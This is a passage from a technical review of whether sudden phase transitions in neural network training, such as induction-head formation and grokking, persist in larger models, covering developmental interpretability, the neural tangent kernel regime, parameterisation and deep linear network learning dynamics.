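# Whether the phase transitions seen in neural network training persist as systems become more capable

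## What a phase transition in training is, and what it would mean for one to persist

A neural network learns through small changes to its internal numbers, called weights, over thousands or millions of steps. Most measures of its performance improve smoothly, but some abilities appear suddenly after a long period of little progress. Researchers call these events "phase transitions", a term borrowed from physics.

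The best-known case in language models comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 34 transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, through training. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it should predict better the more text it has already seen. Early in training, the models gained almost nothing from text beyond about the first fifty tokens. Then, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer became much better at using earlier text, and the size of that gain barely changed for the rest of training. The change appeared as a small bump in the curve of total loss, the usual measure of training progress.

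Researchers have closely studied most phase transitions in training only in small networks. Whether they also occur in much larger and more capable systems is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "transition" and "persist" mean.

### Loss, checkpoints and scale

The loss measures how badly a network predicts. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens:

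$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the tokens, each predicted from the text before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The path the weights take from start to finish is the training trajectory.

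The bump was so small because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If a new skill improves prediction by a full nat, but only on one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by 0.001 nats, which is too little to notice on the curve. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning (better prediction through use of earlier text, with no change of weights) by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. That gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, a comparatively large change. The probability given to the correct token had been less than 1.2 times as high late in the passage as early in it, and it became about 1.5 times as high.

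A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point during training. Researchers reconstruct a trajectory from its checkpoints, so they can't tell how suddenly a change happened between two of them. Olsson and colleagues had checkpoints from only 15 points in time for their large models, so they counted the evidence from those models as weaker. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights or the order of its data. If a jump appears at the same point under many seeds, the training set-up probably causes it, rather than chance in one run.

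"Scale" can mean model size, the amount of training data, or compute, which is the total arithmetic used in training. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large model trained on little, so a claim about "larger" systems has to specify which of the three is larger. Model size covers the number of weights (also called parameters), the number of layers, and their width. A separate theory of width, based on an object called the neural tangent kernel, bears on whether very wide networks learn new internal features at all.

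Induction heads and grokking come up often in this literature. Attention heads are units that a transformer uses to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then rather suddenly gets them right. Researchers know it almost entirely from narrow, closed problems such as modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face), where the network trains on the same examples many times.

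### Three meanings of one term

In its loosest sense, a phase transition is an S-shaped curve in which some measure stays flat, changes quickly, then flattens again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, uses the term about this broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in internal representations. It does not assume that the two shift together or that either is discontinuous. "Transition" without further qualification usually has this broad meaning.

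The shape of a curve is not enough to identify the cause of a change, and the choice of axis can make a gradual change look sudden. In a run of 100,000 steps, a change that starts at step 30,000 and continues to the end takes up 70% of the run. On a logarithmic time axis, which is common in plots of grokking, the same change fills about a tenth of the width and looks abrupt.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) gave two stricter definitions in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their "dynamical transition" concerns the training trajectory. A critical point of the loss is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Near a critical point, gradient descent takes tiny steps and the loss plateaus. If the point is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, the trajectory eventually leaves in a direction that lowers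 the loss. A dynamical transition occurs when the trajectory moves from near one critical point to near another, with no other critical point in between.

The definition works best where the plateaus are clear. In the discussion beneath the October 2023 announcement of Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, the mathematician Daniel Murfet loosened it for larger systems. He wrote that there may be no clear plateau in those systems, but that it may still be reasonable to think of critical points as dominating the trajectory. That may well be right, but without a plateau the loss curve no longer identifies the transition, so researchers need other evidence for it.

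The "Bayesian transition" does not concern a training run at all. A Bayesian statistician keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, the posterior, and updates it as data come in. After $n$ samples the posterior is proportional to

$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior, the distribution before any data. Now imagine just two regions of weight space. Region A holds a million times as much prior probability as region B, but the weights in B have a loss lower by 0.01 nats per sample. The data multiply B's odds by $e^{0.01n}$. At 1,000 samples A is still ahead by about 45 to 1, at 2,000 samples B leads by nearly 500 to 1, and they swap places at about $n = 1{,}380$. Chen and colleagues call the sample size at which two regions change order the critical sample size. Real regions are not uniform boxes like these, and singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian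 statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, supplies the proper accounting.

Of the three senses, the Bayesian one is closest to what physicists mean. The formula above has the form of a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Ice melts at the temperature above which liquid water has the lower free energy (roughly, energy corrected for the number of ways the molecules can arrange themselves). A derivative of the free energy jumps at that temperature, though the jump is perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. For physicists, a phase is a property of a whole distribution over states, whereas a training run is a single moving point. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), the proposal that started the current debate, concedes that physics has no meaningful notion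 of a phase transition in one particle, and that one SGD run is the analogue of one particle.

The two strict senses are not necessarily connected, as Chen and colleagues point out. If two regions lie far apart, or a high ridge of loss separates them, the posterior can jump from one to the other even though gradient descent never moves between them. They conjecture a link in the opposite direction, which they call the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". It says that when training shows a dynamical transition, a Bayesian transition between the same two regions underlies it. The idea is attractive because the same loss landscape shapes both kinds of transition, but it remains a hypothesis.

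People can look at the same curve and disagree about whether it shows a phase transition. A commenter on the Timaeus announcement asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in non-toy networks, and suspected that the S-shaped curves around induction heads were unrelated to the minima of any energy. Murfet answered that no one had yet established Bayesian transitions in such networks, but that he was reasonably confident they existed.

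### Training time and model size

An S-shaped curve may have either training time or model size on its horizontal axis. A curve over training time follows one network through its checkpoints, while a curve over model size compares many networks, usually measuring each once, at the end of training. "Emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones without any hint in the smaller models' scores, are transitions over model size.

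A transition over training time can produce one over model size. Suppose an ability arrives abruptly after 200 billion tokens in a small model and after 50 billion in a large one. A laboratory that trains both on 100 billion tokens will find the ability only in the large model. Its plot of ability against size will show a jump, even though the small model would have gone through the same transition with more training. A jump across sizes also doesn't show that any model changed abruptly during training, because final scores can leap from one size to the next even if every run improves gradually. Barez and colleagues describe sharp changes over both training time and model size, whereas Hoogland and colleagues consider the transitions during training most important.

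### What "persist" could mean

Somebody who asks whether transitions persist in larger systems might be asking any of four things:

1. Recurrence: does the same transition occur in larger models?
2. Timing: does it come at a time that small models predict?
3. Visibility: is it still abrupt, and can anyone see it?
4. Novelty: do transitions appear that no small model shows?

The answers can differ for the same event. Recurrence is about the mechanism, so a similar bump in a larger model's loss curve is weak evidence until somebody has found the same mechanism forming in that model. Timing can be measured in tokens or as a fraction of the training run, and a transition that occurs at the same token count in two runs can fall at very different fractions of them. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning arrive between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which was perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through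 training for their large models but would be much further through a shorter run.

A model may go through phase transitions that don't show in its total loss. In *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) objected that the loss curves of large language models just go down, with no sign of plateaus and drops. Murfet guessed that this is because a large model learns many things at once. While one part of it is stuck at a critical point for some structure, another part is steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling without a plateau. On this account, only a change that affects nearly everything the model does, such as the switch to in-context learning, would show in the total loss. Other transitions would be local to some of the weights or to some kinds of data.

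A smooth loss curve does not rule out transitions, and Barez and colleagues make the same point about the curve's derivative. But smooth curves are not evidence for hidden transitions either, so anyone who proposes one has to name a measurement that would reveal it, and then make that measurement. Murfet himself told Filan that it was still unclear whether phases and transitions matter in very large models, and that current theory offers little basis for distinguishing one scale from another.

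Novelty is the hardest of the four to study using only small networks, because a novel transition is by definition one that small networks do not undergo. At most, they could contain a precursor to it.

### The 2023 agenda and its doubts

The question took its present form in July 2023, when Hoogland and colleagues set out a research agenda called developmental interpretability. The name alludes to developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it grew from an embryo. They proposed to understand a trained network by studying, one transition at a time, how its internal structure forms, whereas most earlier work had tried to analyse the finished network. Their working hypothesis was that enough of what a network knows, though not necessarily all of it, emerges in transitions for them to be a valid organising principle.

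They also listed ways this could turn out to be wrong. Transitions might be "too infrequent", with a few large structures such as induction heads forming that way and almost everything else accumulating gradually. They might be "too frequent", happening almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to pick out those that matter. They might be "too large", each involving most of the model, so that explaining one is no easier than explaining the whole network. Or they might be "too isolated", so that researchers could understand each structure but have no way to combine them into an account of the final model.

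Growth in scale does not obviously help with any of these. If Murfet's picture of many overlapping local changes is right, "too frequent" looks like the most natural worry for a very large network. Timaeus, which pursued the agenda and was run by Hoogland and two of his co-authors, worried about "too infrequent". In its launch announcement, it said the strongest critique it knew of was that nobody could yet say how common transitions were, or whether they made a good target for alignment. In the comments, Murfet described a spectrum from "big" transitions that reorganise the whole network to "small" ones that need finer instruments to detect. He said the programme could fail if there were a few big transitions and then nothing until the small end, with everything relevant to safety there, where studying it takes a great deal of compute or much more sophisticated ideas. By February 2024, Timaeus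 reported that its research had significantly reduced the uncertainty about how common and how detectable transitions are. Murfet gave Filan his caution about very large models about ten weeks later, in May.

Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the agenda and thought it among the most interesting in AI alignment, but she doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. She argued that singular learning theory might explain why networks generalise to new data, whether or not they learn in jumps. In her view, a good part of the programme would remain valid even if transitions turned out to be rare.

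John Wentworth argued the opposite in a comment on Hoogland and colleagues' post, saying they had undersold the case for transitions. Within a phase, he argued, change is slow and continuous, so observers have plenty of warning and can extrapolate where behaviour is heading, which makes safety problems much easier. At a transition, change is sudden and extrapolation fails, so he considered transitions the points one most needs to detect.

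He called this version hand-wavy, but it has an advantage over the working hypothesis because it does not require transitions to be common. A single transition that brought a dangerous ability would be enough. Barez and colleagues conclude that, in practice, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model, and trends fitted to small models offer limited insight into large ones.

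The argument depends on what the observer measures. Behaviour can jump after the mechanism behind it has been growing gradually for some time, surprising only people who were watching the behaviour. Murfet, in the same discussion, called training and test performance lagging indicators of a transition, though he did not know whether internal measurements would detect a structure as it starts to form. Three years later, according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for such early warning is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism before searching saved checkpoints for its beginnings.

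## The kernel regime, and whether larger networks enter it or leave it

If a network's weights barely move during training, it behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of features, and its training loss falls smoothly throughout, without jumps. This is the kernel regime, or lazy training. In the feature-learning regime, or rich training, the network's internal representations change substantially. Theory puts some very wide networks in the kernel regime, so transitions might fade as models grow. They might instead become more common if growth pushes models toward feature learning.

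### Why a fixed kernel rules out plateaus

Write $f(x;w)$ for a network's output on input $x$ with weights $w$. While the weights stay close to their initial values $w_0$, a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The output can still be a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, comes from the same gradients:

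$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w)$$

The kernel measures how far a training step on $x'$ moves the output on $x$. If the two gradients are perpendicular, learning about one input has no effect on the output for the other.

Now take the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f_i-y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the target for example $i$, and let the step size shrink until training becomes a continuous flow. The weights follow $dw/dt=-\sum_i (f_i-y_i)\nabla_w f_i$. The chain rule then gives the motion of the outputs. With all outputs and targets collected into vectors, it reads

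$$\frac{df}{dt}=-K(f-y)$$

This equation is exact for any network at any point in training, as long as $K$ is the kernel at the current weights. A network is in the kernel regime when $K$ hardly changes as it trains.

If $K$ is constant, its eigenvectors split the error into independent components. An eigenvector here is a pattern of errors across the training examples that $K$ rescales without mixing it with other patterns. The component with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ starts at some size $c_k(0)$ and decays exponentially, so the loss is

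$$L(t)=\tfrac12\sum_k c_k(0)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}$$

Every term falls fastest at the start and then slows down, so the sum does too. The loss therefore cannot plateau and then drop, because it would have to start falling faster. Cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, has no such simple formula, but the conclusion is the same. For a linear model it is convex in the weights, and a convex loss never speeds up its fall along a continuous gradient flow.

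The argument needs two qualifications. First, a single exponential looks like a step on a logarithmic time axis, so the error of a network with widely spaced eigenvalues can look like a staircase even though it never changes abruptly. Second, the argument covers only training examples. On new examples the components can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the error can start out flat, as $2e^{-t}-e^{-2t}$ does. The second qualification matters less for language models, which mostly train on text they have not seen before.

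### One small network in both regimes

The network $f=ab$, with two weights, one input and a target of 1, shows both regimes. The gradient of $f$ is $(b,a)$, so $K=a^2+b^2$.

If the weights start at $a=b=10$ and we subtract the initial output of 100, the network's output starts at zero. The product $ab$ then only has to rise from 100 to 101 to reach the target. Each weight moves from 10 to about 10.05, a change of 0.5%, and $K$ goes from 200 to 202. The error shrinks almost exactly as $e^{-200t}$, halving by $t\approx 0.0035$.

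Now start with equal weights and $ab=0.001$. The kernel is only 0.002, so the output hardly responds to training. The two weights stay equal by symmetry, which makes $K=2f$, and the equation of motion becomes

$$\frac{df}{dt}=2f(1-f)$$

Its solution is an S-curve. The output reaches a tenth of its target at $t\approx 2.35$, half at $t=\tfrac12\ln 999\approx 3.45$, and nine tenths at $t\approx 4.55$. Over training, $K$ grows a thousandfold, from 0.002 to 2.

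The jump comes from feedback, because the gradient for each weight scales with the size of the other, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The same feedback operates in the run from 10, but the weights there are already so large that a 0.5% change makes no visible difference. Geometrically, the start is slow because training begins near $a=b=0$, which is a saddle of the loss. The S-curve is therefore a dynamical transition in the strict sense, from the neighbourhood of a saddle to a minimum. Networks with several modes of this kind can produce several steps.

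### What decides the regime

The claim that networks "leave" the kernel regime can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that a single network starts training with a nearly fixed kernel and begins to change its features later, that wide networks learn features to a different extent than narrow ones, or that more capable systems are further from the regime, whatever their shape.

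The effect of width depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. In the NTK parameterisation, the output is a sum over $N$ hidden units divided by $\sqrt N$. If all the units contribute equally, each has to change by only about $1/\sqrt N$ to change the output by 1, which is 10% at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000. At infinite width, the units do not change and the kernel is fixed.

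The maximal update parameterisation (µP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu named in 2021, removes this effect. It divides the output by a further factor of $\sqrt N$ and raises the learning rate to compensate, so each unit has to change by a similar amount at any width. µP chooses initial sizes and learning rates so that every layer's features change as much as they can while training stays stable, and this change does not shrink with width. (Practitioners also use it to carry learning rates from small models to large ones.) Infinite width alone therefore does not determine whether a network is in the kernel regime. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the regime depends on how initialisation scale, learning rate and width relate to one another.

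µP still leaves one number free. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divide the output of a µP network by a constant $\gamma$, which they call the richness parameter. Their simplest model has $L$ layers that share a single weight $w$, which starts at 1. Its output is $(w^L-1)/\gamma$ and its target is 1, so training has to bring the weight to

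$$w_*=(1+\gamma)^{1/L}$$

With two layers, the weight ends at 1.005 when $\gamma=0.01$ and at about 32 when $\gamma=1{,}000$. Up to rescaling, these are the two runs of $f=ab$ above. Networks with $\gamma$ far below 1 are lazy, those near 1 are rich, and those far above 1 are what Atanasov and colleagues call "ultra-rich".

Several other settings have the same effect as $\gamma$. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) list large initial weights, small targets and a large multiplier on the output as ways to put a network in the kernel regime. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, summarizes these settings as the ratio of the initial weights to the target. When the ratio is high, a small change to the weights is enough to fit the data.

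The learning rate matters because the derivation assumed tiny steps. In the lazy regime, the largest rate at which squared-error training converges smoothly is proportional to $\gamma^2$. Slightly above that rate, the loss can rise sharply and then fall as the weights move to a flatter region, a process researchers call a catapult.

Depth helps keep networks out of the kernel regime. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a post on a forum for AI alignment research, prompted the question of whether ordinary networks should stop learning features as they scale up. Its author answered that the kernel becomes fixed only if the ratio of depth to width approaches zero. Designers usually increase both, but the answer is reassuring only if depth keeps pace with width.

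More data per unit of width also tends to move a network away from the kernel regime, since the same weights have to fit more examples and usually move further from their initial values. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, trained a small network on datasets of increasing size. The kernels all started at about the same size, but with larger datasets they grew more for the same drop in training loss.

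Some people dispute that a fixed kernel means no features form. John Wentworth objected in the comments on the forum post that the relevant features might be combinations of many neurons, whose tiny changes could add up. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also claims that features can keep evolving in the lazy regime if the network has at least two hidden layers and uses ReLUs, a common type of unit. The smoothness argument depends only on $K$ staying fixed, so it holds whichever side is right about features.

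### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how far real training strays from a fixed kernel. They trained ResNet20, a small image-recognition network, for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. Every 0.4 epochs, they measured how much the shape of the kernel had changed, ignoring its overall size. It changed very fast for the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. The slowdown also appeared in a run without late cuts to the learning rate, so those cuts were not needed to produce it.

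They then tested how useful the kernel was at each stage. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained the linear model. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at initialisation. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as full training.

So the networks did most of their essential feature learning early. They then moved towards the kernel regime as training continued, behaving increasingly like kernel methods, though with a kernel that the data had shaped. The early burst of learning does not look like an S-curve, because no plateau came before it.

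A more recent measurement shows the same order of events in a vision transformer, which processes images. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the NTK on 10 fixed inputs through 800 epochs. The NTK's distance from a reference kernel fell sharply within the first 50 epochs, and from epoch 219 on, the NTK matrix looked the same at every checkpoint. Ten inputs is a small sample, and 800 passes over one dataset is very different from language-model pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. There seems to be no published measurement of the NTK during such pretraining, though it would be the most direct evidence on which regime large language models occupy.

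Grokking seems to run in the opposite direction. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network starts out lazy, fits its training examples with its initial features, and only later learns features that generalise. Their main example is a two-layer network learning a quadratic function of $D$ inputs. A kernel method needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$. For $D=100$, that is roughly 10,000 against 100. They found grokking at intermediate dataset sizes, where a lazy network has too few examples to generalise with its initial kernel but enough to generalise once its features change.

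A multiplier on the network's output, $\alpha$, controlled the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss. Larger values made the network lazier and lengthened the delay. Small values removed it, and adjusting $\alpha$ also made grokking vanish in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The networks in the paper's main examples grokked without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights) and while the overall size of their weights was increasing, which counts against earlier theories that shrinking weights cause grokking.

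*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives the idea a more formal basis. In its analysis, the network reaches the lazy solution in a fast phase, then moves in a much slower phase to the solution that a network in the rich regime would find.

Real runs are less tidy. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that the network's representations are already improving well before it groks, and cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which the NTK also changed noticeably during that time. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that the effects of $\alpha$ can get mixed up with those of other training settings, which limits the lazy-to-rich interpretation. The output scale does control the delay in Kumar and colleagues' examples, but a strictly fixed kernel before grokking looks more like a limiting case than a description of typical runs.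 (The circuits that form during grokking are a separate matter.)

The account also requires a training set of limited size. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training loss and test loss are then the same. A language model that sees most of its text only once is close to that situation, so its pretraining should not show a long gap between memorising and generalising.

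### Wider networks

Nikolaou and colleagues tried to find the width at which feature learning fades. They trained plain networks of three and four layers on small amounts of data from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and averaged over 20 runs. They used a standard initialisation that leads to the kernel limit at infinite width. For each network they measured the NTK's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, and computed how much it grew during training relative to its initial value:

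$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}K_{\text{best}}-\operatorname{Tr}K_0}{\operatorname{Tr}K_0}$$

Here $K_0$ is the initial kernel and $K_{\text{best}}$ is the kernel at the point of lowest test loss. The ratio is zero in a perfectly lazy network. They also measured the kernel's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter for learning.

In narrow networks the effective rank grew steadily with width. Beyond a certain width it levelled off, and in most cases the trace ratio began to fall at about the same point. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this crossover, at about 500 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10, as the maximum width for feature learning. Above that width, the trace ratio scaled as width to the power of about −0.8 in the shallower networks and −0.7 in the deeper ones, so a tenfold increase in width reduced it by a factor of five or six.

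They compare these widths with the feed-forward layers of language models, which have 14,336 units in Mistral-7B and between 18,432 and 73,728 in Google's Gemma models. They say the thresholds don't carry over directly to transformers, so the widths alone don't show that language models are deep in the kernel regime, as the comparison might suggest. Their experiments also used little data, which favours lazy training, and the harder dataset had the higher threshold. The trace measures only the size of the kernel, so the ratio would miss a kernel that became more aligned with the task while its trace stayed the same.

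Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, explain why ordinary training can keep learning features at large widths. Most practitioners use what Haas and colleagues call standard parameterisation, rather than the NTK parameterisation or µP. It combines a common random initialisation with one learning rate for all layers, tuned at each size. In practice, the best rate often shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$ as the width $n$ grows, which is a tenfold reduction from width 100 to width 10,000. Older theory implied that the rate must shrink in proportion to $1/n$, a hundredfold reduction over the same range, or training would become unstable, and that feature learning disappears at such small rates.

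The older theory is right that a network's raw outputs (its logits) blow up if the learning rate shrinks too slowly as the network gets wider. Suppose the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-s}$, where $n$ is the number of activations feeding into the last layer. One step changes each weight in that layer by about $n^{-s}$, in a direction that lines up with the activations. The contributions add together and change the logits by about $n^{1-s}$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases if $s$ is below 1. Under squared error, the larger outputs cause larger errors and gradients, and training diverges.

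Under cross-entropy, the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities. The error signal sent back to the earlier layers is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so it stays bounded however large the outputs get. Haas and colleagues show that for $s$ between ½ and 1, the outputs diverge while the hidden layers remain stable, which they call "controlled divergence". At $s=½$, every hidden layer keeps learning features in the infinite-width limit.

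They also ruled out the explanation that larger learning rates stay stable because weight updates and activations gradually become less aligned in finite networks. In transformers of several widths, this alignment depended very little on width, even after about 2,000 batches. A catapult early in training did not explain the larger rates either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also used cross-entropy, so the loss function alone doesn't explain why their networks became lazier. The small datasets and the choice of learning rate may have contributed. The result of Haas and colleagues seems a better guide for language models, because it concerns the usual way of training and their experiments include a GPT-style model on text. Their criterion for feature learning requires only that the changes in hidden layers don't vanish as width grows. The changes need not be useful or sudden.

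### More capable systems

No one in the literature appears to argue that AI systems leave the kernel regime *as they become more capable*, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis. None of the theories above includes capability as a variable, so an argument for the claim has to rely on something else, such as task difficulty or training length.

There is some evidence that the kernel approximation gets worse as tasks get harder, at least for image tasks. An experiment described in a forum post compared ordinary training with the solution from the network's own initial NTK. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet, a much larger and more varied image collection. Much wider networks narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

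Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a reason. They rank the components of a task by how fast the initial kernel learns them, fastest first, and assume that the eigenvalue of the $k$-th component falls as $k^{-p}$. A fixed kernel then learns the components up to about rank $t^{1/p}$ by time $t$. If the part of the target beyond rank $k$ shrinks as $k^{-p\beta}$, the remaining loss falls as $t^{-\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how well the task suits the initial kernel, and they call tasks with $\beta$ below 1 hard.

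In their model, feature learning changes this exponent only for hard tasks:

$$L(t)\sim t^{-\beta}\ \text{(fixed kernel)},\qquad L(t)\sim t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}\ \text{(feature learning, }\beta<1)$$

For $\beta=0.3$ the exponent rises from 0.30 to 0.46, so halving the loss takes about 4.5 times as many steps instead of 10. For easy tasks, feature learning can lower the loss but does not change the exponent. Since real datasets seem to be mostly hard in this sense, a theory that assumes a fixed kernel would underestimate how quickly large networks improve.

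On hard tasks the kernel also keeps growing throughout training, so even a slightly rich network eventually stops behaving like a lazy one. With $\beta=0.5$ this happens at a time of about $\gamma^{-3}$, where $\gamma$ here is the relative speed at which features change. Leaving out constants, that is 1,000 for $\gamma=0.1$ and 1,000,000 for $\gamma=0.01$.

The closest thing to a theoretical case for the hypothesis is that capable systems train for a long time on difficult material, and both push a network out of the kernel regime. But a weak system trained for as long on the same material would leave it too, so the argument does not depend on capability itself. Moreover, Fort and colleagues' networks became more kernel-like as they trained and improved.

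The model's exponents matched those of plain four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle, and of convolutional networks (a standard design for images) trained on an enlarged version of MNIST. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster. Bordelon and colleagues used squared error and plain SGD, while most modern models train with cross-entropy and adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. The theory is less developed for transformers. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives tight bounds for nearly lazy training and describes the full feature-learning case as open.

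### What the regime means for transitions

A network in the kernel regime cannot go through the kind of dynamical transition seen in the two-weight example, because its kernel never grows and its training loss never starts to fall faster. An induction head is an internal mechanism that was not there at initialisation, so the language models in which Olsson and colleagues watched induction heads form cannot have been in the kernel regime at that point. Those models were much smaller than today's largest, but given µP and the results on standard parameterisation, greater width alone is no reason to expect such changes to stop.

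Strong feature learning can make transitions easy to see. Atanasov and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ in several kinds of image network, including vision transformers, and trained them on a stream of fresh or heavily altered images. At small $\gamma$ the networks behaved as kernel theory predicts. At large $\gamma$ the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, sometimes followed by further steps. So plateaus and sudden drops can occur in networks with more than a handful of weights, and without repeating a small dataset.

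The length of the plateau depends on richness and depth. At a fixed learning rate, the first drop came after a time roughly proportional to $\gamma$. A richer network can train at a higher rate, up to about $\gamma^{2/L}$ for depth $L$, so the shortest plateau lasts on the order of $\gamma^{1-2/L}$ steps in networks with three or more layers. For $\gamma=10{,}000$ and ignoring constants, that is about 100 steps at depth 4 and 1,600 at depth 10. These very rich networks usually matched or outperformed those with $\gamma=1$ if they trained for long enough. A developer who chose settings purely for performance could therefore end up with a network that learns in visible steps. It is unknown whether today's language models are close to that rich.

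During the plateau, the kernel of the networks' last hidden layer aligned with the task before the loss moved, an effect known as silent alignment. In this case an internal measurement gives warning of a jump in behaviour, but the researchers knew which task to compare the kernel with. Someone watching a language model for an unexpected ability would not know this.

The kernel regime made the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wary of intuitions that rely on networks building up structure gradually. He thought one should at least check that alignment methods also work in this regime, where in some sense everything is there from the start and training only nudges the weights. He did not think real training stays there, because the number of data points is large relative to the width and many gradient steps are useful in practice. Developmental interpretability would do badly on his check,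 since it studies structures as they form and a network with a fixed kernel forms none. That weakness seems tolerable for language models, which do form such structures, but the approach depends on feature learning continuing at scale.

But feature learning does not guarantee visible jumps in the loss. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the features keep changing, yet the loss follows a smooth power law. Even moving from lazy to rich training only gradually steepens the model's loss curve. Leaving the kernel regime makes abrupt learning possible, but whether it is visible in the total loss depends on how many things the network is learning at once and how their timing overlaps.

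## Why networks learn in steps, and whether the steps average out

A network can learn in steps and still have a smooth loss curve if there are many steps and each is small. Theorists have explained the steps in three ways: networks learn strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones, some mechanisms are useless until all their parts are in place, and networks learn common skills before rare ones. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations for larger networks.

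### Strong patterns first

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how deep linear networks learn. These networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, so a single matrix could compute the same output. Training is still nonlinear, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others.

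If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the correlations between inputs and targets split into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. Suppose the weights start small and the modes do not interfere with each other. In suitable units of time, the network's version of a mode, $u$, then grows as

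$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

For $s=1$ this is the equation of the two-weight network $f=ab$. A mode that starts at $u_0$ reaches half its strength at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is nearly inversely proportional to the strength. With $u_0=0.001$, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach their halfway points at 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. The squared-error loss, half the sum of $(s-u)^2$ over the modes, starts at about 10.5 and falls in steps to about 2.5, then 0.5, then zero.

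Each mode takes about $2.2/s$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength, whatever its initial strength. Lowering the initial strength from a thousandth to a millionth moves the halfway points to 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. The plateaus get longer, but the drops take as long as before.

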